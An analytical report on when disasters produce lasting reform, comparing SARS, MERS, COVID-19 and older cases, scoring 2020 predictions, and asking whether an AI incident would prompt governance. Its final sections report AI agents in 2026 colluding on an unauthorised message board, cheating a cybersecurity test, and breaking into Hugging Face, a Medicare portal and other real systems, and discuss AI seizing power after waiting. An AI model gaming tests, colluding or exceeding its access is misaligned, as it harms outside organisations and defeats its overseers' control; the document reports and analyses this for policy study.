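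South Korea learned from Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, which infected 186 people and killed 38 there in 2015. Much of the spread happened in hospitals, which the government refused to name for more than two weeks. Legislators then required officials to publish where patients had been, gave investigators access to phone location and card payment records, and created a fast route for approving tests in an emergency. A different party held the presidency by 2020, but the new government kept and used these powers. Officials met test manufacturers a week after the first COVID-19 case and approved the first test eight days later. However, the published movements sometimes let neighbours identify and shame patients.

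Canada seemed to learn just as much from SARS, which killed 43 people there by WHO's count. It founded the Public Health Agency of Canada in 2004, and a new Conservative government established the agency in law in 2006. But officials neglected important parts of the system. The agency's outbreak warning network stopped sending alerts in 2019. Canada's auditor general found that the network issued none when COVID-19 appeared, and that the agency rated the risk to Canadians as low until mid-March 2020. Ontario bought about 55 million masks after SARS and let most expire.

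By November 30, 2020, Taiwan had reported 7 COVID-19 deaths (roughly 0.3 per million people), South Korea about 530 (roughly 10 per million) and Canada about 12,000 (roughly 320 per million). The United States had about 810 per million.

*Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread* suggests that countries with more than 100 SARS cases and a fatality rate above 10% did well against COVID-19. Canada met both conditions but fared worse, so experience with SARS was not enough. It was not necessary either, because New Zealand had hardly any SARS but very few COVID-19 deaths in 2020. Geography also helped Taiwan and South Korea, which could control arrivals more easily than Canada could control its border with the United States.

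Taiwan responded well to the pandemic in 2020, but it was later slow to vaccinate older people, and about 15,000 people there had died of COVID-19 by the end of 2022.

### The reforms nobody remembers

Failed reforms are harder to find because they leave less behind. During a bird flu scare in 2006, California bought three mobile hospitals, 50 million respirator masks and 2,400 ventilators. In 2011, during a budget crisis and under a new governor, the state stopped paying to maintain them. This saved at most $5.8 million a year, and little of the equipment was usable when COVID-19 arrived. The federal government handed out about 85 million respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them.

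Leaving out disasters that did not lead to lasting reform can make any feature of the successes look important. Suppose 10 of 100 disasters led to lasting reform, and 8 of those 10 had an obvious culprit. If 72 of the other 90 also had one, the share is 80% in both groups, so having a culprit made no difference. The cases below include some disappointments, but they are mostly famous events and cannot show how often disasters lead to reform.

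| Event | Deaths | Main reform and time taken | Lasted 20 years? | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | About 105 | Safety review of new drugs, 8 months | Yes | Kept thalidomide off the US market |
| North Sea flood, 1953 | 1,836 in the Netherlands | Delta Works, begun within a year | Yes | No deadly flood disaster since |
| Thalidomide, 1957–61 | Thousands of babies, nearly all outside the US | Proof that drugs work, 3 months after the US press reports | Yes | Better trials, but slower approvals |
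| Loss of *Thresher*, 1963 | 129 | SUBSAFE, 54 days | Yes | No certified submarine lost |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 0 | INPO, 9 months | Yes | Fewer shutdowns, partly due to stricter regulation |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | BioShield, under 3 years | Yes | 27 products, but no similar attack |
| SARS in Taiwan, 2003 | 37 to 181 | Revised law and command centre, about a year | Yes | Very few deaths in 2020 |
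| SARS in Canada, 2003 | 43 | National agency, about 18 months | Yes | Poor warning and expired masks in 2020 |
| Bird flu scare in California, 2006 | 0 | Mobile hospitals and stockpile, the same year | No | Little left by 2020 |
| MERS in South Korea, 2015 | 38 | New testing and tracing powers, about a year | Too early to tell | Early tests and few deaths in 2020 |

### What made the difference?

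The number of deaths explains very little about which disasters produced lasting institutions. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody but changed the nuclear industry, while the 1918 flu killed about 675,000 Americans and led to no comparable reform in the years that followed. SARS killed about as many people in Canada as MERS did in South Korea, but South Korea was better prepared in 2020. COVID-19 did not produce the strongest institutions either, despite its high death toll.

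Having a plan ready helped more. The 1938 drug bill and van Veen's plans for dams had both been drawn up before disaster struck, as Kingdon's theory would predict. Earlier, a 1916 flood that drowned more than 50 people had led the Dutch to approve a dam that engineers had designed decades before. But the nuclear utilities created INPO from scratch in nine months, so an existing plan is not essential. COVID-19 falls in between, because experts had many proposals, but the White House's full plan came only after Congress had passed its largest relief laws.

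Having a clear culprit seems less important. The drug company that sold the elixir was easy to blame, but nobody caused the North Sea storm, and the FBI did not name its suspect in the anthrax case until 2008, four years after BioShield became law. People can agree on a remedy without agreeing on whom to blame, but with COVID-19, Americans disagreed about both.

The remedies could be expensive. The Delta Committee expected its plan to cost up to 2 billion guilders, a huge sum for a small country. Who paid, and for how long, mattered more than the total. Drug companies pay for their own trials, and utilities pay for INPO. The Dutch still have to maintain their barriers, but a half-built dam was an obvious reason to keep spending. Pandemic preparedness has neither advantage, since taxpayers fund most of it and it is never finished.

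Organised groups with something to lose can help protect a programme. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* proposes cutting BioShield, which buys from companies that often have few other customers, by 15%, but abolishing the Medical Reserve Corps, which has more than 260,000 volunteers and costs only $6 million a year. The companies' influence may help explain the difference, but the administration may also care more about the threat from anthrax and smallpox. Such companies do not always get their way either, and Moderna lost its bird flu contract.

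A shared stake matters more when an industry can control the danger itself. Nuclear companies could inspect one another's plants. COVID-19 gave many industries a reason to want preparedness, but none of them had the means to provide it. Airlines and hotels, for example, lost enormous sums, yet they cannot stop a new virus from spreading, and they had no equivalent of INPO to join.

Repetition probably also helps. The Dutch had lived with storm floods for centuries, and Taiwan and South Korea faced COVID-19 while many officials still remembered an earlier coronavirus outbreak. But Canada had the same recent experience as Taiwan and used it less well. Outbreaks have been frequent since 2020, but mpox and bird flu have been too mild for most people in rich countries to see them as a repeat of COVID-19.

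Everyday use helped these institutions last, as it did some of the capacities left over from COVID-19. FDA reviewers assess drugs every week and INPO inspects plants all year, so their staff keep practising. But Canada's warning network deteriorated even though it had daily work.

None of this amounts to a formula. Seven factors that can each be present or absent give 128 possible combinations, and the table has only ten cases. With so few, a perfect pattern can easily be luck. Suppose that five of eight reforms succeeded, and that each factor was present in five of the eight cases purely at random. The chance that a particular factor would match the successes exactly is 1 in 56. If someone tested seven independent factors, the chance that at least one would match is

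1 − (55/56)⁷ ≈ 12%.

The real risk is higher because anyone choosing the factors already knows how the cases turned out. But rejecting a rule takes much less evidence than establishing one. Three Mile Island is enough to show that mass death is not necessary for lasting reform, and the 1918 flu is enough to show that it is not sufficient.

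## How did the predictions of 2020 turn out?

Predictions made in the first months of COVID-19 are a fairer test of how well anyone understands what a disaster will change than later explanations of why some disasters led to lasting reform, because people writing those explanations already know how each disaster ended. People made a great many predictions in 2020. *Covid-19 Reshapes the Future* (2020), from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggested that the pandemic had set off perhaps the "greatest intellectual explosion of futures thinking in human history".

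### Twelve predictions and a rule for scoring them

To be scored, a prediction must name an outcome that can be checked by a certain date. Hardly any of these forecasters gave a date, so the deadline for the rest is December 2026. A prediction is right if the outcome clearly happened, partly right if only some of it happened or it did not last, wrong if it did not happen, and too vague if someone could reasonably claim success whatever happened.

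Most of the twelve predictions come from two collections published in March 2020. For *Coronavirus will change the world permanently*, Politico asked more than 30 scholars and writers what would change. Leo (2020) reproduced many of the answers, with their authors' names, in *Coronavirus Will Change the World Permanently*. The other collection, *How the World Will Look After the Coronavirus Pandemic* (Mahbubani and colleagues, 2020), gathered the views of 12 foreign policy experts. One of them, Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, set out a fuller argument that April in *The Pandemic Will Accelerate History Rather Than Reshape It* (Haass, 2020). In *No, Coronavirus Will Not Change the Global Order* (Nye, 2020), the political scientist Joseph Nye was also sceptical that the pandemic would change everything.

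Bill Gates was more hopeful. According to Perper, he said in an April 2 interview that the lack of preparation had cost the world trillions of dollars. The Independent reports that he expected governments to be prepared in future. The last prediction comes from the notes to *Toby Ord on existential risk, Donald Trump, and thinking in probabilities*, a podcast interview with an Oxford philosopher who had just published a book on existential risk.

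| Forecaster | Prediction | Score | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haass, April | American leadership and global cooperation will weaken further | Right | The United States left WHO, and several rich countries cut aid |
| Haass, March | Global public health governance will become modestly stronger | Partly right | New outbreak rules took effect, but WHO lost its largest donor |
| Stephen Walt, political scientist | Many governments will be reluctant to give up emergency powers | Partly right | Some US governors used them for over a year, but at least 21 states passed limits |
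| Eric Klinenberg, sociologist | Americans will invest substantially in public goods, especially health | Partly right | Budgets rose, but the CDC's was back near its 2019 level by 2026 |
| Sonja Trauss, housing campaigner | Respect for public health experts will partly recover for at least 35 years | Wrong | Confidence in medical scientists fell 10 points between April 2020 and October 2025 |
| Steph Sterling, policy advocate | Government will replace market incentives in developing and making medicines | Wrong | The United States still relies on companies, and cancelled many of their vaccine projects |
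| Cathy O'Neil, auditor of algorithms | A larger and angrier Occupy Wall Street will follow | Wrong | The anger that changed health laws was about restrictions, not inequality |
| Gates | Governments will be prepared for future outbreaks | Wrong | Mpox vaccines already existed but were slow to reach poor countries |
| John Ikenberry, political scientist | Democracies will turn inward, then find a new kind of internationalism | Too vague | The second half has no date |
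| Nye | The United States will remain pre-eminent | Too vague | The answer depends on whether the measure is wealth, weapons or leadership |
| Peter Coleman, psychologist | The shock could reduce political polarisation | Too vague | "Could" allows for any outcome |
| Notes to the Ord interview | The crisis might make people take worse risks seriously | Too vague | Nobody said what taking them seriously would involve |

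Several of these scores are debatable. Haass's two predictions are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because governments can agree on better rules while cooperating less in other ways. His April prediction is right only about the direction of change. He also thought the pandemic would speed up existing trends, which nobody can confirm without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

Klinenberg did not say how long the new investment would last, so a rise that faded within a few years does not make him simply wrong. Trauss deserves credit for giving a date, even a distant one, but her prediction has already failed because the recovery had to last the whole 35 years. Gates saw his own record unusually clearly, writing in March 2023 that the world had not prepared as much as he had hoped (reported in Mikhail, 2023, *Bill Gates says the world must create ‘a fire department for pandemics’*).

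Writers on existential risk mostly avoided firm predictions about politics. The University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020), a profile of Ord, described COVID-19 as closer to a warning shot than to the catastrophes that worried him. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) was gloomier, arguing that the failure to prepare for COVID-19 was a bad sign for a future with greater dangers. Ord estimated a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century, but the outcome of a single century cannot show whether that estimate was right.

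Giving a date does not make a prediction clear. CSIS's *World Order after Covid-19* looked ahead to 2025–2030 and beyond, but its forecast of a "more fragmented world order" has no agreed measure. In early 2021 Foreign Policy's *How the world will look in 2021 and beyond* promised "permanent" shifts in power, which no deadline could ever confirm. (Haass had remarked a year earlier that he was not fond of the word.)

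This list cannot show how often forecasters were right. Someone who knew the results chose these twelve predictions from thousands, based on their subject, and magazine editors had already chosen the contributors. Four of the eight predictions clear enough to score were wrong. Even if those eight were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of wrong predictions would run from about 16% to 84%.

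### What larger studies found

Two research teams avoided this problem by asking many people the same questions in advance. *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists’ Judgments* (Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues, 2023) first examined 719 statements by 213 psychologists in press articles from the first two months of the pandemic. More than a quarter were about matters outside the speaker's expertise, and 47% came with no stated reason. When psychologists gave reasons, they mostly cited current events, such as people hoarding toilet paper, and only 21% of the reasons referred to research.

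The team then asked 717 scientists, about 80% of them psychologists, and 394 members of the public to predict how American society would change. After six months, the team could check ten of the topics, including depression, violent crime and trust in other people. The scientists predicted the direction of change correctly 50.5% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. After a year, when data existed for only five topics, they were right 35.1% of the time.

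The scientists' accuracy varied widely by topic. In their six-month forecasts, 89% correctly predicted a rise in depression, but only 13% were right about life satisfaction, which most expected to fall. In their one-year forecasts, only 9% had the direction right for depression, probably because most expected the early rise to last. The scientists were no more accurate than the public, and those who said they had expertise in a topic did no better on it.

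Unforeseeable events cannot fully explain these results. In autumn 2020, Hutcherson and colleagues asked 270 scientists how the same things had already changed over the previous six months. They were right 51.9% of the time. Good data on most of the topics did not yet exist, so they still relied on news and personal experience. People who felt more confident were more likely to get the direction right but overestimated the size of the change.

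*Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) reports two tournaments in which forecasters had more help. In the first, 86 teams received more than three years of monthly data on up to 12 measures, including political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias, and predicted their monthly values from May 2020 to April 2021. Six months later, 120 teams, some of them from the first tournament, used newer data to forecast the second half of that period.

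The researchers measured accuracy with the mean absolute scaled error:

MASE = average size of the forecast's errors ÷ average month-to-month change in the earlier data.

If a measure had usually moved by 2 points a month before the pandemic and a team's forecasts missed by 5 points on average, the team's score would be 2.5. Lower scores are better, and a score above 1 means the forecasts were less accurate than simply repeating last month's value would have been before the pandemic. That is a harsh standard for an unusual year, so Grossmann and colleagues also compared the teams with three simple statistical models. One used the historical average, one assumed random changes from the latest value, and one extended a straight trend line.

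In the first tournament, the teams clearly beat all three models on only one of the 12 measures, and on eight they did no better than a group of 802 ordinary Americans. In the second, they clearly beat all three models on five measures, but their errors for political polarisation were about twice those of the straight line.

In the tournaments, teams that used past data did better than those relying on theory or intuition alone, and simpler models did better than complicated ones. Experience in earlier forecasting competitions and published research on the topic also helped, though the effects were small. Confidence had no clear relationship with accuracy. Hutcherson and colleagues found no benefit from expertise, but they measured it by scientists' own descriptions of what they knew.

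New data also helped teams make more accurate forecasts. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the average error for November 2020 to April 2021 fell from 2.54 to 1.99 once they had six more months of data. Many measures had moved sharply at the start of the pandemic and were returning to their earlier levels.

Both studies covered attitudes, behaviour and well-being over a year or less. They did not test whether anyone can predict laws, budgets or the survival of a government agency. Budgets may be easier to forecast because they change slowly, but a single election can change them abruptly. The volunteers were not a random sample of social scientists. The results are still a good reason to doubt confident forecasts of how a disaster will transform society.

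### Why hopeful forecasts went wrong

Psychologists and members of the public tended to predict more harm than occurred. Forecasts about politics were often too optimistic, since many writers thought that a shock this large would have to bring reform. Gates called COVID-19 the biggest event people would experience in their lives and expected preparedness to follow. In *Life Post–COVID-19* (Susskind, Manyika and colleagues, 2020), Daniel Susskind recalled that Rabbi Jonathan Sacks had called the pandemic "the nearest we have to a revelation for atheists", a comparison Susskind had found apt at the time. But a frightened public can demand action without agreeing to fund it every year afterwards.

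Many writers also expected people to learn the same lesson. Trauss thought that sceptics would come to respect science because the effects of the virus, unlike those of climate change, would be immediately visible. Coleman hoped that a common enemy would unite Americans. He cited a study of 850 long-running conflicts between states, which found that more than three-quarters of the conflicts ended within ten years of a major shock. That figure is weaker support than it seems, because it does not show how many shocks left a conflict unchanged.

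Others foresaw the disagreement. Ikenberry wrote that nationalists, critics of China and liberal internationalists would all find new evidence for what they already believed. Robin Niblett, then head of the British think tank Chatham House, expected that leaders who failed would be tempted to blame others. In his April memo *Pandemic I* (2020), Gates predicted that some people would want restrictions lifted sooner and might break the rules. He advised leaders to encourage compliance, but his advice did not allow for leaders who would side with the rule-breakers.

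The early months also gave a misleading picture of what would follow. Tom Nichols, who had written a book on the rejection of expertise, told Politico that the virus had "already forced people back to accepting that expertise matters". This was reasonable in March 2020, when confidence in scientists was high and Congress was quickly passing enormous relief laws, but both the confidence and the fast legislation depended on a temporary emergency.

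Some of these writers were trying to encourage readers as well as inform them. The journalist Ed Yong explained in Nieman Storyboard's *Can deep reporting answer the ultimate coronavirus question* that he had ended a grim forecast for *The Atlantic* on a hopeful note to make readers feel empowered. Several Politico contributors hedged with "one hopes" or "might". Scoring appeals for reform as forecasts is a little unfair, but policymakers should not rely on them as forecasts either.

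### A better forecast for April 2020

A useful forecast would have given probabilities for specific events, based on what followed earlier outbreaks. SARS and Ebola had led to new rules and organisations, and researchers had described the cycle of panic and neglect. The probabilities below are invented, but the reasons for them were available at the time.

| Event | Probability | Reason | Did it happen? |
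|---|---|---|---|
| Congress creates a new preparedness body by the end of 2023 | 90% | New bodies had followed earlier outbreaks and attacks | Yes |
| WHO members adopt stronger outbreak rules by the end of 2025 | 75% | They had done so two years after SARS | Yes |
| The CDC's regular budget for fiscal 2026 is less than 10% above its 2019 level, after inflation | 65% | Attention and money usually fade | Yes |
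| Congress approves $10 billion for preparedness over several years, outside emergency laws, by the end of 2024 | 15% | BioShield's ten-year fund was little more than half that size | No |
| At least ten states limit emergency health powers by the end of 2022 | 15% | Some people already opposed restrictions, but states had rarely limited these powers | Yes |

Forecasters often judge such a list with the Brier score, the average of

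(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time always scores 0.25. These five forecasts score about 0.19, and the last one accounts for more than three-quarters of the total. A hopeful forecaster who gave 95%, 90%, 20%, 70% and 5% would have scored 0.41. Neither score is evidence of skill, because it is easy to choose sensible questions and probabilities after the event.

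A good forecast would also have depended on who governed the United States. According to a spring 2020 analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, the future of international cooperation would depend on whether the country chose constructive internationalism or kept to President Trump's course. The United States did each in turn, and it reversed its position on the International Health Regulations when the presidency changed hands. A forecaster could have given separate probabilities for each party's time in office, and then considered which reforms would survive a change of party.

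Some of what followed was almost impossible to foresee. In April 2020 no country had approved an mRNA vaccine for any disease, so few people would have thought to ask whether a health secretary would cancel mRNA projects after the technology had succeeded. But the first Trump administration had closed the White House's global health security directorate in 2018, soon after the West African Ebola outbreak. That was reason enough to give a substantial probability to a later government dismantling something useful, even without knowing what.

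## Would an AI disaster prompt lasting governance?

Many people who worry about advanced AI hope that a limited AI disaster would act as a warning shot and bring rules strong enough to prevent an irreversible one. No such disaster has happened, but some have used COVID-19 to test that hope since 2020. A series of break-ins by AI systems in 2026 added more direct evidence.

### Would anyone recognise the warning?

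Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but one sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate more because they fear looking foolish than because they doubt there is a fire. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

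Yudkowsky argues that there will be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, because people will be able to explain away every advance. Experts close to the work can also miss what is coming. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. But this argument is mainly about noticing that a technology is near. A disaster, such as a hospital that has stopped working, is harder to explain away than an impressive new program.

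Grace (2021) replied that even real fire alarms don't work this way. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats while an alarm rang. Grace thinks concern usually grows as evidence accumulates, discussion increases, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. Social pressure slows this process but doesn't stop it. If Grace is right, a society can come to take AI seriously without any single decisive event, though perhaps not quickly enough.

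Daniel Kokotajlo doubted in March 2020 that AI would give much warning. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, he argued that there is only a narrow range between an AI too weak to scare anyone and one too capable to fail if it tried to seize power. An AI within that range would have good reason to wait. He put the chance of an AI partly succeeding in such an attempt and then failing at about 5%. One commenter expected much more ordinary trouble, such as AI employees embezzling money and assistants threatening their users. Developers would gradually eliminate those failures, and might be left with only well-hidden ones that take longer to appear. Fixing the visible failures could therefore make AI look safer than it was.

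*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the old assumption that an AI catastrophe would come without warning looks weaker now, partly because AI systems have turned out to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others. It also says that almost nobody is working out what to do when a warning comes.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks that hoping for a disaster to prompt governance does harm. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she imagines an AI that runs equipment in intensive care units killing several thousand patients. The news would come from one hospital at a time. Some hospitals would blame a power cut and others a bad software update, and by the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest. Elmore argues that a warning works only if people already know what such an event would mean, recognise it quickly,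 and can see what to do next, so campaigners have to do the same persuading whether or not a disaster is coming.

Elmore's example of a wasted warning is an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model behaved deceptively. Safety researchers had long said such a result would be a reason to stop, but when it came, they argued about what it meant. The contributor who called the term "warning shot" circular adds that early failures will often look clumsy or even funny, so developers will patch them and carry on.

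### The argument from COVID-19

*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020) was among the first papers to draw the comparison. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the world over years instead of suddenly. Optimists expected this to be safer because people could learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem. Krakovna pointed out that institutions had all these chances with COVID-19 too, and most wasted them. Unless institutions improved, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

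After the pandemic began, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, advised people to push for better policy on biological risks as a "practice-run for AI". The obvious goal was a ban on gain-of-function research, the risky pathogen experiments that President Trump later restricted. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) judged that the effort had achieved "approximately nothing". He thought a ban should be far easier to achieve than limits on AI, because only a handful of researchers wanted to do the experiments, while there are enormous commercial incentives to rush ahead with AI.

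The argument has this form:

1. COVID-19 was about as strong a warning as governments ever get.
2. Governments did not turn it into lasting protection.
3. An AI disaster would be at least as hard to act on.
4. Governments would therefore probably not turn an AI disaster into lasting protection either.

A larger disaster is not necessarily a stronger warning. COVID-19 did more harm than almost any other event in living memory, but people disagreed about its cause and the remedy. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody, yet it changed the nuclear industry within a year. A much smaller AI incident could therefore be a stronger warning than the pandemic, if its cause were clear and a remedy were ready.

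The second premise is mostly right about American funding but too sweeping as a general claim, since some new rules, agencies and laboratory skills have lasted. Soares's own test case, gain-of-function research, also turned out less badly than he expected. A commenter asked him in 2022 whether a restriction on the research within a year would change his estimate. Trump's order restricting it came in May 2025, after that deadline. However, Kokotajlo had predicted that if COVID-19 killed millions, most people would support more money for preparedness. It did kill millions, but the extra money did not last.

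Even if both premises were true, they would describe a single case. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that governments turn 60% of major warnings into lasting protection or only 20%. If COVID-19 counts as a plain failure, the probability of the hopeful view becomes

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 33%.

The expected success rate for the next warning falls from 40% to about 33%, which is a modest reason for pessimism. Kokotajlo made the same point without calculating a rate, and thought there was still perhaps a 10% chance of getting a government to behave sensibly about AGI.

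Other replies to Soares listed threats that governments had handled well, including the Y2K computer bug, the security of former Soviet weapons and the tracking of asteroids. One defender of Soares answered that these successes don't help much, because AI is so difficult that governments would have to do better than they ever have. Much of the disagreement is about how much governments would need to do. The historical record offers some encouragement if audits, incident reports and some power to delay dangerous models would be enough. But none of the reforms that followed past disasters comes close to what would be needed if safety requires every major country to stop building more capable AI.

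### How an AI disaster would differ from a pandemic

The third premise compares AI with COVID-19, and only some of the differences favor lasting governance of AI. An AI incident will often involve an identifiable company, which usually has records of what the system did, whereas the origin of COVID-19 is still unsettled. Courts and regulators also know how to deal with companies. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so rules for them would not close schools or keep people from their jobs, as pandemic restrictions did. This should make a public backlash less likely.

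AI companies have far more to lose from regulation than virus researchers did, and more money to spend on resisting it. They can also present AI as the remedy. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* quotes Anthropic's argument that it should keep releasing models that criminals can misuse because the same abilities make the models crucial for defence. That may well be true, but it means that an attack carried out with AI can increase demand for AI. If a hostile country carried out the attack, people might blame that country and want their own government to build AI faster.

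Some AI disasters would also be hard to trace to AI. A pathogen designed with AI might show no sign of it. The user could have spread the work over several accounts, and the AI company might have deleted the conversations or prefer to conceal them. An attack by a company's own agents during a test would be much easier to trace, so the chance of a useful response depends heavily on which kind of disaster comes first.

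Timing may be the biggest difference. Few presidents will face a severe pandemic, which weakens their reason to prepare for one. If serious AI incidents had a 50% chance of occurring each year, the chance of at least one in a four-year term would be

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%.

A president who paid for protection would then probably see it used, and could lose votes by neglecting it. Each new incident could also reopen the policy window before interest in the last one had faded. But people can get used to frequent small incidents, a problem that *Warning shots for AI existential risk* calls "frog boiling". The warnings may also come too soon before a catastrophe for governments to act. The American drug bill of the 1930s spent five years in Congress before a disaster got it passed, and AI can change completely in that time.

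Some researchers therefore want governments to prepare before any disaster. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) notes that other fields built trust between organisations over decades, often after a crisis, and argues that AI governance will have to build it before one. Preparing early is difficult when nobody knows what to prepare for. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) reports that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which would exclude many dangers from advanced AI. It suggests identifying capabilities that would help in many crises instead of planning for one scenario, as Britain did with influenza.

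### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented incident began in July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments communicated on an unauthorised message board. They found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the cheating accepted. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. At least one agent declined to join and described the activity as malicious.

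Outsiders learned this much because OpenAI let in investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They spent six days at the company, unpaid. OpenAI had first reported that its agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Everyone agreed on whose agents had carried out the attack, but the agents' reasons were harder to establish, and preventing another attack depends on knowing them.

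A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access as American air crash investigators, by law if necessary. METR has called for companies to log such incidents and for outsiders to investigate or review the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

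An OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". This case is closer to Elmore's fears, because the public did not know about the breach for three months and so could not react to it.

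Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models, like OpenAI's, had also entered other companies' systems.

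These incidents were sudden and, once known, easy to trace to a company, but they did not cause the kind of suffering that makes people demand change. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The term is reasonable if a break-in counts as harm, but these events were much closer to Three Mile Island than to COVID-19.

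### Which responses did the incidents cause?

Governments and companies did a great deal in the second half of 2026, but some of it had started earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Link to the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| June | US executive order on early government access to new models | None with the July break-in, which came later |
| September 29 | White House accord with six companies | Probable, but other causes contributed |
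| November 9 | Paris Call, signed by six countries and ten companies | Possible |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | Direct |
| November 30 | Britain proposes a Manchester Compact | Weak or indirect |
| December 3 | Deadlines for carrying out the accord | Follows from the accord |

The most forceful federal action of the year came before the July break-in. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that set up a voluntary system to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Officials were evidently already worried about powerful models, so not everything that followed the break-in should be attributed to it.

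The September accord is harder to interpret. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a four-point plan that includes internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as self-regulation. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the plan covers protection against AI systems getting access they should not have. That is what went wrong in the summer. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

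But the break-in was more than two months old by then, and on September 14 Trump had called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month probably also affected the timing. Coxon, a researcher, warned that AI could cause human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. This looks more like Grace's account than Yudkowsky's, since incidents accumulated, outsiders investigated them and an insider spoke up, without any single alarm.

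The remedy was not new either, which fits Kingdon's view that policy windows favour existing proposals. In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT appeared, seven companies had promised the Biden White House that they would have outsiders test their models.

California's lawsuit is the clearest consequence of the break-in, because the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. Australia's plans for tougher rules followed the Medicare breach just as directly. Both responses depended on having a company to hold responsible, which governments did not have with COVID-19.

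The summer's events are less closely tied to the international efforts. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, a promise the summer's events may well have encouraged. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Governments had been producing voluntary declarations at AI summits since 2023, so France might have sought one even without those events.

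Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a Manchester Compact on keeping humans in control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports Andy Burnham's warning that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Burnham was warning about a future danger rather than responding to a particular break-in, but the incidents probably made other governments more willing to listen.

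### The five-stage test so far

AI passed the attention stage quickly. Within about three months of the break-in, heads of government were discussing the larger danger of losing control over AI, not just the security of one website. It is less certain that they believe in this danger. Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails, but two weeks later he said his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

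Adoption has been fast but shallow. The White House's AI task force met the six companies in December and set a deadline for appointing external auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That deadline is December 31, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports further dates in January for control standards and board reviews. These dates make it possible to identify a company that does nothing. But the commitments are only "morally binding", so nobody can enforce them in court. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) had warned that an emergency might lead only to "shallow, local patches", and the audits could become one if auditors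 check paperwork without addressing the causes of the behaviour.

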